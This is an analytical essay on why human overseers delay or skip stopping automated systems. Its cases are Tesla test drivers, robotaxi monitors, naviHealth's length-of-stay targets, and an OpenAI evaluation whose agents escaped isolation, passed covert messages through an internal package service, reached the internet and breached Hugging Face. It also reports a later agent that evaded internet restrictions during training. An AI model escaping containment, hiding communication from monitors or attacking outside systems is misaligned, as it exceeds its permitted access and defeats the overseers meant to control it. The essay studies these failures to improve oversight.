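Some of Tesla's test drivers have described seeing a mistake and deliberately letting it continue, unlike the Tempe operator, who missed the danger because she wasn't looking. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises a Business Insider investigation into a group of testers called Project Rodeo. The reporters interviewed nine current and former drivers from the project and three engineers who had worked on Tesla's driver-assistance software. They came from California, Florida and Texas, and most asked to remain anonymous.

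One of the project's teams specialised in "critical interventions". Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*, which quotes the investigation at length, cites three drivers from this team and five others familiar with its work. They said the team's drivers were supposed to let the software carry on after a mistake and take over only to prevent a crash. The drivers said they let cars run red lights, swerve into other lanes and break speed limits because supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over.

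According to Braga, when drivers stepped in because they felt uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had done so too soon. Even drivers on other teams felt they had to tolerate risky situations to keep their jobs. One former driver, John Bernal, said that nobody told him to break the law, but that the company strongly implied he should. Another said that, on a drive with his trainer, the car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked, and the cyclist jumped off his bike in terror. The trainer called the driver's reaction "perfect".

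The engineers wanted drivers to take over late because, according to one former engineer, the team didn't get to understand what had happened if drivers kept stepping in too early. Another compared such a driver to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle, so the child never learns to ride.

This is mainly a case of trust-building, with added organisational pressure from the supervisors. In the threshold model, drivers criticised for early takeovers have more to lose from a needless stop, and drivers praised for a near miss have less to lose from waiting. The drivers still had a strong reason to prevent a crash, since they were in the car. But the comparison with a child learning to ride fails because the cyclist had not agreed to take part.

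Tesla also had less dangerous ways to get at least some of this information. According to Electrek, Tesla's competitor Waymo reportedly has a team that does similar work in closed environments with dummies. A company can also simulate what a car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Neither method reproduces everything that happens on a public road, so late takeovers probably did teach the engineers something extra. But the engineers' explanations don't include any estimate of the risk to other people, which is needed to judge whether the extra information was worth it.

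All of this is testimony, and Business Insider chose whom to quote. Neither Braga's article nor Electrek's includes a reply from Tesla. Several drivers gave consistent accounts, and internal documents supported what they said about the cars' behaviour, so their description of events seems credible. Their claims about what supervisors wanted rest mainly on their own word, although the engineers' explanation makes those claims more plausible. None of the nine drivers said they had been in an accident. That is some evidence that people can take over late and still avoid one, but nine drivers are far too few to show that taking over late was safe.

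### Monitors and remote drivers in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, mostly with a safety monitor in the car. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, a repost of an Electrek article, reports 14 crashes by January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles. Some were very minor, such as backing into an object at 1 or 2 mph, but one car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight ahead. Tesla had withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene, missed the danger or waited too long.

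Details that Tesla released later show that cars also crashed after a remote operator had taken control. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two of these crashes. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. ArenaEV reports a third collision during a remote intervention, in Houston, which caused a minor bumper scrape.

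In these cases, someone intervened and the intervention ended in a crash. A person who takes over remotely may know less about the surroundings than the person monitoring from inside the car. An engineer who takes over from a coding agent halfway through a job could make a similar mistake. The decision to step in should therefore depend on how well the overseer can handle what comes next, and stopping the system will sometimes be safer than taking over its work.

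In September 2026, Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*, reports that the regulator was in contact with Tesla about the rollout. Nobody inside the car can steer it, so any steering intervention would have to come from outside.

None of these reports shows that Tesla told its robotaxi monitors to hold back from intervening in the way the Project Rodeo drivers described. Crash data would be a poor way to find out, because it doesn't include late takeovers that narrowly prevent a crash.

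### When takeovers count against the company

At the time of the NTSB report, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the self-driving system had disengaged. Companies can easily be ranked on these figures, and a company looks better if its cars drive further between disengagements. But a company may report few disengagements either because its software rarely needs help or because its test drivers rarely intervene.

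Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a year and its drivers take control 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. If the drivers let the software continue in the 50 least alarming of those situations, the published number of miles per takeover doubles to 2,000 without any improvement in the software. If each of those 50 situations had an independent 1% chance of ending in a crash, the company would have about a 60% chance of finishing the year without an extra crash.

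The NTSB cites a 2019 paper by Koopman and Osyk that criticises the California requirement on similar grounds. A company could reduce its count of disengagements by letting the software continue closer to the limits of safety, while a more cautious company could report more of them. This criticism concerns when the software disengages. It also applies to drivers, but only if managers pass the pressure on to them, because the law requires the company, not the driver, to report.

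This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive studies had examined how well the states' testing rules worked. A company also has good reasons not to put too much pressure on drivers, because one serious crash can damage its reputation more than many takeovers. Uber had to stop testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash.

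The Uber and Tesla cases don't provide the missing evidence. According to IEEE Spectrum, Arizona's authorities had not collected any information from companies to monitor the safety of their testing. Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk refuses to share Tesla's internal takeover data. The Project Rodeo engineers wanted drivers to take over late because it gave them data, so a company can evidently encourage drivers to delay takeovers without any public ranking.

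Counting problems can also encourage drivers to report them. Fortune describes a volunteer project in which Tesla owners record software problems during their drives. The project recognises its top contributors every week, so drivers gain from reporting a problem and, if anything, may report too many.

The same issue could arise with AI agents. Anthropic reported that interventions per session fell among its own employees, and a company might treat such a fall as progress. If overseers know that their managers want the number to fall, it will become a less reliable measure of how well the agent works.

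### How far the comparison with agents goes

Case reports describe decisions in detail, but people write them because something went wrong or somebody complained. The NTSB analysed the Tempe operator's gaze second by second after the crash, but no one did the same for operators who looked at their phones and didn't crash. Readers therefore can't work out from the case how much her behaviour raised the risk of a crash.

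Larger collections of crashes have a similar limitation. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary customers. It set aside about half, for instance because there was too little information or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes (45%), the car struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. This suggests that the Tempe operator's inattention was not a rare personal failing. But we cannot tell from this figure how often drivers fail to take over, because it leaves out every case in which a driver took over in time.

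Driving also differs from overseeing an agent in how long people have to decide. The Tempe operator would have had a few seconds at best, too little time to consult a colleague or consider what a manager might say. Any pressure had to affect her beforehand, through her habits and instructions. The engineer at the payments company had several minutes, and other overseers may have days. This gives them more time to check what the agent is doing, but also to worry about the consequences of stopping it. Overseers of agents may also be more willing to wait before intervening, because an engineer at a desk doesn't risk injury by waiting too long, as a test driver does.

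## Case reports: decisions not to stop or override inside organisations

A test driver notices danger, judges it and brakes herself, but in a company these tasks are often split between people. An agent may therefore keep running even though one person has noticed trouble and another could stop it. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

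OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is mostly about the agents, but the company also describes what its staff noticed and did. Much of that account involves Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages.

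| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
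| 5 July | Artifactory had gone down late the day before. Responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the known security holes |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | They resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
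| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. At least one team knew, but OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether it told anyone. According to the technical report, in early July the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

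The decision of 27 June is the closest to the one the engineer at the payments company faced. People had noticed something odd and traced it to a particular evaluation, then let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, but OpenAI says they "advised" that it could. If they only gave advice, somebody else made the decision, and OpenAI doesn't say who that was or how much that person knew.

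Staff intervened firmly on 5 July but resumed the evaluations two days later. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore have achieved little by itself. To prevent the breach, staff would also have had to find out, before starting the next run, what the agents were doing.

The response on 19 July shows how much harm a delay can do even when people are willing to stop the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The delay may be partly because the alert came shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, but OpenAI doesn't say where the responders were or when they first saw the alert.

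### Nobody has published the on-call staff's reasons

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June, either in the technical report or in its summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains no employee's reasoning. When WIRED asked why staff who knew about the message board had apparently not told the executives in charge of security, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

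The independent investigation provides little evidence about the decisions to let the run continue and to restart the tests. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they had agreed not to cover how effective the company's safeguards and its own investigation were. Nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later, after those decisions had been made. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before it was published.

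Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If these researchers knew this in May, awareness of the problem went well beyond one team. But they may have learned it only while investigating the breach, and Wijk and colleagues don't say which.

Records that could explain the on-call staff's motives may still come out. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's has issued a subpoena. The most useful records would be the messages that the responders exchanged on 27 June with whoever was running the evaluation. Until such records appear, any account of the staff's motives is a guess that can only be compared with what people evidently knew at the time.

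### Information that did not reach the people in charge

The decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July is the easiest to explain. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident knew that somebody had compromised Artifactory, but not that the agents had been using it to communicate. If so, fixing the known vulnerabilities and resuming would have seemed reasonable. WIRED reports that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

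All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and people in charge have an interest in saying that nobody told them. But the explanation also reflects badly on the company. Responders had connected the alert to the message board eight days before the incident of 5 July, so OpenAI is admitting that an important finding did not reach their leaders. In the summary, it concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and it promises clearer rules on who can stop a run.

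Warnings easily get lost when several groups each know only part of what happened. One team saw internet access in May, responders saw the message board in June, and the July responders found the administrator-level compromise. If the first two groups each had an independent 70% chance of passing their finding on to the leaders, both findings would have reached them only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

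Missing information explains the advice on 27 June less well, because the responders had already made the connection by then. They may not have known about the internet access in May, and knowing about it would have made the June activity look worse. They may also have understood less than the technical report implies. OpenAI wrote the report two months later, when the company knew what the message board had led to, and a phrase like "improvised message board" may be clearer than anything the responders wrote down at the time.

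Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation. That seems fair for the attack itself, which OpenAI traced to its agents a week after it ended. But a tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and people investigated it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert helps only if its recipients respond differently. This is presumably why the company now also expects them to pause a run when they can't rule out a serious problem.

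### A danger that looked like part of the test

The on-call staff may have underestimated how serious the activity was. ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so an alert about hacking during the test is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. As an invented example, if one run in 1,000 gets dangerously out of hand and always sets off such an alert, while ordinary runs set one off half the time, the probability that a run is dangerous after an alert is still only about one in 500.

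In the threshold model, a one in 500 chance of failure is enough to justify a stop if a missed failure would do about 500 times as much harm as a needless stop. Responders who thought the worst outcome was a broken internal service would have estimated the harm at far less than that, so leaving the run alone would have seemed sensible. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of its kind, so the responders had no earlier example to suggest how bad it could get.

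But besides the alert, the responders had found that agents meant to work separately were leaving each other messages. If only one ordinary run in 50 did that, the same calculation would put the probability of a dangerous run at about 5%. However, the researchers' remarks to Wijk and colleagues might suggest that improvised message boards had been appearing since May without visible harm. If so, staff who knew of them could have come to see them as normal.

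OpenAI's statements support this explanation for early July. The company says in its summary that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containing the agents. Stuckey wrote that the theory investigators were working with was "wildly different" from what they know now. For 27 June, misjudged severity seems the most likely of the four explanations, mainly because it requires the fewest unreported facts. But it isn't established, because staff who recognised the danger and didn't want to delay the evaluation could have given the same advice.

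The evaluation also gave people a reason to hold back that resembles the wish to build trust. It was meant to find out what the models could do with fewer restrictions, and stopping a run would spoil the result. Someone who expects alarming behaviour and wants to measure it will probably need a lot of evidence before intervening. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff thought this way, but people overseeing any test that invites an agent to do dangerous things would have the same reason to hold back.

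### Release dates and the employees' warnings

The best evidence of production pressure comes from a New York Times report of September 2026, which DT Next reprinted. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the workers, who spoke anonymously, the company added no security protocols in response.

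The Times saw messages containing the warnings, so the evidence for them isn't only people's recollections. The warnings also proved well founded. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations that led to the breach. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security. In the replies that the Times printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

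If the account is right, production pressure affected how closely OpenAI monitored its tests. This could have contributed to the advice of 27 June even if nobody on call felt pressure. With better monitoring, the responders might have seen what the agents were saying to each other and judged the danger correctly. Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars had a comparable effect.

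No source provides evidence that the on-call staff expected trouble if they stopped the run, or that this expectation influenced their advice. Both would be needed to show that pressure affected them directly. DT Next doesn't connect the executives' reply with the events of 27 June. At least some of the agents in the ExploitGym evaluations of late June used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it isn't clear that stopping them would have delayed a product, although the results might still have mattered for other models' release dates.

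OpenAI restarted the evaluations within two days of taking Artifactory offline. That is consistent with both haste and a sincere belief that it had fixed the problem, so the timing doesn't help decide the question. 27 June was a Saturday, so the on-call staff may have had fewer colleagues to consult, but nobody has reported that they did.

The Times also reports that in July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI how it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An employee who heard about this might hesitate to raise a problem. But the exchange took place after the advice of 27 June and involved outsiders, so it is weak evidence about what the on-call staff expected.

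### What hindsight can excuse

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The warning signs at OpenAI look obvious in a table that leaves out every alert that came to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled in the previous year. If they had handled 300 and rightly let the run continue in 299, their advice would look much more reasonable than if this alert was the first.

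Some of these decisions are easier to excuse than others because their consequences were harder to foresee. Nobody could have been expected on 27 June to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But internet access was recognisable at the time as a problem, because the company had forbidden it in that environment. The team that saw it in May could have reported it as a broken rule without predicting where it might lead. Perhaps the team did report it and the report went no further.

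OpenAI is inconsistent about how much its staff should have seen. It says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it says that they "should have". Only the second wording implies that the company fell short of a standard. Both statements begin with a reference to hindsight, which leaves open whether staff could have met that standard with what they knew then.

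### A numerical target at naviHealth

In the OpenAI case, nobody has produced a rule telling staff to avoid stopping a run, but a case from American health insurance involves something much closer to one. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, managed the care of older patients recovering in nursing homes and similar places after leaving hospital. It used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need to stay.

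In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT that naviHealth expected its staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length an algorithm predicted, and narrowed this target to 1% for 2023. Former employees told them that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Like people overseeing AI agents, these employees had to decide whether to override a system's output when it looked wrong, although the algorithm was not an agent and they weren't stopping a running process.

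A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgment. Suppose a case manager has 25 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target applies to the total of 500 days. A 3% margin gives her 15 spare days, enough to let two patients stay a week longer than predicted. A 1% margin gives her five, so she can't give even one patient an extra week unless others leave early. If the target applied to each patient separately, one extra day would put that patient 5% over.

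UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. It said that the prediction is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true, but the target could still have had a strong effect. If managers judge staff by how closely patients' stays match a prediction, the prediction will influence decisions even though a person formally makes each one.

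Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in the same month as the STAT report. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the algorithm or the target had deprived any patient of care that the insurer owed them.

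### Explicit targets and diffuse pressure

An employee with a target like naviHealth's can tell fairly precisely how an override will count against her. In the threshold model, each extra day she grants uses up part of a known allowance, and she can see when the next one will get her into trouble. OpenAI's executives reportedly wanted to keep to release dates, but they didn't specify how much delay was acceptable. An on-call responder who had heard about this would have had to guess how much the company would tolerate, and one who hadn't might not have been affected. Pressure without a stated limit therefore probably influences people less evenly, and a cautious employee may imagine a stricter limit than any manager would have dared to write down.

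Some targets fall between the two. The software firm had an explicit goal of doubling merged changes, but the goal did not cover overrides, so reviewers had to work out for themselves the consequences of holding up a change.

An explicit target is easier to challenge and to study. A journalist can publish it, and a court can ask the company to justify it. A researcher with naviHealth's records could compare stays in 2022 with those in 2023, when the margin reportedly shrank. If stays moved closer to the predictions although the predictions had not improved, the target probably changed what staff did. The researcher would need more data, such as how many patients returned to hospital or won an appeal, to find out whether patients suffered.

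The pressure at OpenAI can't be tested in a comparable way, because nobody can say when it began or how much it increased. But the company could review every alert from the past year in which responders considered stopping a run, hide the outcomes, and ask independent experts which runs they would have stopped. If the responders had let many more runs continue than the experts would have, especially in the weeks before a release, pressure would be a plausible reason. If they were equally lenient all year, it would make more sense to look at how they judge severity.

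## Ways to protect an overseer's attention

An employer can protect an overseer's attention by asking for less of it, or by having the agent stop if she doesn't respond. Researchers have tested few such measures on people overseeing AI agents, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning and experiments with older automation.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

The engineer at the payments company switched off her agents' approval prompts because one appeared every minute or so. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce, to be saved for decisions that need human judgment. In their scheme, an organisation specifies what an agent may do without approval, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgment. The agent must wait for explicit verification before a consequential step, a requirement they call action gating. A person reviews related actions as a batch once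 the agent has finished a unit of work.

Reviewers can check code edits in batches because they can still reject an edit after the agent has made it. Batch review comes too late for irreversible actions such as deleting a database, so the agent needs approval before it takes them.

Suppose the engineer's four agents produce 200 prompts a day, ten of them about actions that nobody could undo. If she spends ten seconds on each prompt, she spends 33 minutes a day on approvals and gives the dangerous ones no more thought than the rest. If only those ten reach her, she can spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. That is still less than the ten minutes she needed to check the table, but much closer.

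She might approve those ten just as automatically. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest asking users a question when the stakes are high, such as what their approval assumes. The engineer would have answered that she assumed the agent was working on the test copy, which she hadn't checked.

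If each answer takes a minute to write, the overseer spends ten minutes a day on ten answers, but more than three hours on 200. Asking for reasons is therefore practical only after someone has cut the number of prompts. Even then, she may start pasting in the same sentence every time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Their position paper includes no experiment on how many mistakes the questions would prevent.

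A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. Rewriting a table is routine on a test copy, so a filter that relied on the agent's own description would have let through the action that caused the engineer's disaster. A filter that checked the database's address would have flagged it. A filter can still help even if it misses some dangerous actions. If it sends her 90% of them and she catches 80% of those, she stops 72%. To do as well without a filter, she would have to catch 72% of the dangerous actions while answering 200 prompts a day.

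Another AI model can select which actions need the overseer's attention. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the Hugging Face incident. All of those runs had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work. Users are unlikely to leave it on if it interrupts them constantly.

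### Displays for several agents

Someone running several agents can't read everything the agents write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing about 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Even one agent therefore writes at least six times as fast as its overseer reads, so the overseer's display has to be limited to a selection of the output.

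Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, usually three at a time. The developers said they overlooked agents that had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which extends a developer's existing tools with a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on each other, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that highlights agents needing attention.

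Researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers. Each did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool, in an order that varied between participants. With the tool, participants completed tickets (small units of work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, on average. They reported less effort keeping track and less switching between sessions, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in either.

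The evidence that ParallelPilot helps people notice when an agent needs them comes mainly from participants' own reports of their awareness and of how clear the cues were. The gain in completed tickets is objective, but it measures output. The main results don't include a count of the failures participants missed, so the study doesn't establish that the tool makes oversight safer. Researchers could test this by hiding defects in some of the agents' work and comparing how many defects people catch with and without the dashboard.

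The gain in output may not carry over to safety, for two reasons. The first is that people may use the attention they save to run more agents. The overseer in the earlier example checks five agents in 15-minute rounds and sees 40% of the six-minute warnings. If a display leads her to take on a sixth agent without making her checks quicker, her rounds last 18 minutes and she sees 33%.

The overseer may also come to rely on the display. An agent that is rewriting the wrong table isn't waiting for input, so a dashboard may show it as working normally. Suppose the display flags 30% of dangerous runs. If the overseer still makes her 15-minute rounds, she catches those and 40% of the rest, or 58% in total. If she stops making rounds and waits for the display, she catches only 30%, less than the 40% she would catch with rounds alone. The students in Skitka's study seem to have relied on their automated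 aid in this way.

Even a specific warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to detect it. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alert. Long and colleagues recommend combining the overview with a quick route to the underlying evidence. For the engineer, the overview could simply show the name of the database beside each agent's status.

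### Time, limits and second reviewers

The best argument for protected oversight time, hours when an overseer has no other work, comes from the 1993 flight simulations. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. But those sessions lasted half an hour, and the Uber operator in Tempe looked away although she had little other work, so protected time probably works best in short stretches. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between doing the same work with and without AI, which also maintains people's skills.

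A limit on the number of agents per person is easier to enforce than a rule about attention, but it costs money. In the earlier example, an overseer could see every six-minute warning only if she watched two agents instead of five. If she costs $100 an hour, supervision then costs $50 per agent-hour instead of $20. Suppose each agent has one preventable failure per 100 hours. With the lower limit, she catches the 60% of failures she would otherwise miss, so the extra $30 is worth paying if a failure does at least $5,000 of damage (0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30). Agents with access to customer records could easily do that much damage, but agents writing prototypes are less likely to, so a single limit for all work would be wasteful. A company could instead count only agents that can change live systems. It would also have to limit the overseer's other duties, or they would take up the attention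 that the lower limit frees.

Another option is to add a person, as Uber did when it put a second operator back in its test cars. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss the same things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the Billing task and 8% of those in Conflicts. Two reviewers working independently at those rates would fix 94% of the Billing defects but 15% of those in Conflicts. For the harder defects, a company would do better to give the second reviewer a different job, such as testing the riskiest assumption, than to repeat the first review. Each reviewer may also check less carefully, expecting the other to catch what she misses.

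Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Choosing senior people may help, since the more skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more of the silent defects. A senior engineer who didn't run the agent is also less likely to have a deadline that depends on the result. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues call role separation, in which the overseer doesn't benefit from approving the work.

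But sign-off can move the overload to someone else. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. If she has two hours for reviews, she can spend four minutes on each of the 30 changes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught a silent defect, including the time to repair it. At that pace she would need more than five hours a day. If agents then double her colleagues' output, she has only two minutes per change. Each change also came to receive less review, in much the same way, at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. A rule that only senior staff may approve changes makes reviewers even scarcer.

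The label "AI-assisted" doesn't narrow down the changes much either. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed estimated that they did only about 6% of their coding without AI, so in a team like theirs the rule would cover nearly everything. Requiring sign-off instead for changes that touch payments or customer data, whether a person or an AI wrote them, would leave a senior engineer more time for the changes that could do serious damage.

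### Planted errors

An overseer who rarely sees a failure has little reason to keep checking, and her employer has little idea whether she would catch one. Planted errors address both problems. Yin and colleagues proposed using them to pay overseers for vigilance, and Mitchell and colleagues, who call them canaries, suggest using them to measure it. If an overseer misses some, her employer can give her a break, change her task or retrain her.

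Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. This lets supervisors estimate how many threats each screener detects, even though real bombs almost never appear. It is harder to tell whether the practice makes screeners better at finding real threats, because nobody knows how many real threats they miss. A high score may partly reflect familiarity with the inserted images.

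The same problem would be worse with AI agents. A screener looks for a fairly stable set of objects in one kind of picture, but an agent can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. A team that plants wrong database addresses will learn only how well people spot that kind of error. Yin and colleagues suggest drawing the planted errors from the agent's own past mistakes, which helps, but not with kinds of mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

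Measuring an overseer's detection rate also takes weeks, even with planted errors. Suppose the engineer's team plants two errors a day and she catches 30 of the 40 that she sees in four weeks. She caught 75%, but her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. That estimate is precise enough to show that someone has stopped checking, but not to rank two careful colleagues. If the team relied on real failures instead, at about one a week, it would need most of a year to collect 40 cases and would never hear about many of the misses.

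Planting errors in approval prompts is safer than planting them in an agent's live work. Software could show the engineer a fake request to rewrite a live table. If she approved it, the software would leave the table unchanged and tell her what she had missed. This feedback may itself be valuable, as it perhaps was in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Overseers may reasonably object that this is surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that data collected to support oversight can end up in performance evaluations, and that people may start working to raise their scores. An overseer who fears a bad score can protect herself by flagging everything, so a fair test must also count how often she rejects good work. She has less reason to game the results if her employer uses them only to adjust workloads.

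The overseer may also mistake a real emergency for a test. She should therefore respond to both in the same way, and find out only afterwards which it was.

### Pausing when nobody answers

All the measures so far depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment. A default pause is meant for when nobody does, and halts an activity if no responsible person answers an alert in time. OpenAI adopted a partial version after the Hugging Face incident.

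OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

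So in August the rule still relied on a person to do the pausing. According to its technical report, OpenAI was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond within a short time. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI states that its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

| What the responder does | If runs continue by default | If runs pause by default |
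|---|---|---|
| Misses the alert | The run continues | The run pauses |
| Sees it but can't decide | The run continues | The run pauses |
| Establishes that it is false | The run continues | The run continues |
| Establishes that it is real | She has to stop the run | The run pauses |

If the run pauses by default, inattention causes a needless stop at worst, provided the pause comes soon enough. If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, as assumed earlier, pausing after an unanswered alert is better whenever more than one alert in a hundred is real. The second row may matter even more, because an unsure responder needs a reason to let the run continue and no longer has to justify stopping it. This helps with organisational pressure as well as attention.

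A default pause doesn't help when the responder is confident but wrong, so it would not necessarily have changed the advice of 27 June to let OpenAI's evaluation continue. The on-call staff might have concluded that the alert was false.

The clearest evidence of how the rule has worked comes from 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards in August. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026), and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to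 gain internet access*). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

In this case the monitor and the reviewer were both quick, but the automatic shutdown failed. The Straits Times doesn't explain why the manual stop took so long. The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would be a kind of complacency about the safeguard. The case shows a weakness in any rule that applies only when nobody responds, because someone responded within three minutes and the run still continued. A timer should therefore keep running after an acknowledgement until somebody either clears the alert or confirms that the run has stopped. Companies also need to test the shutdown regularly.

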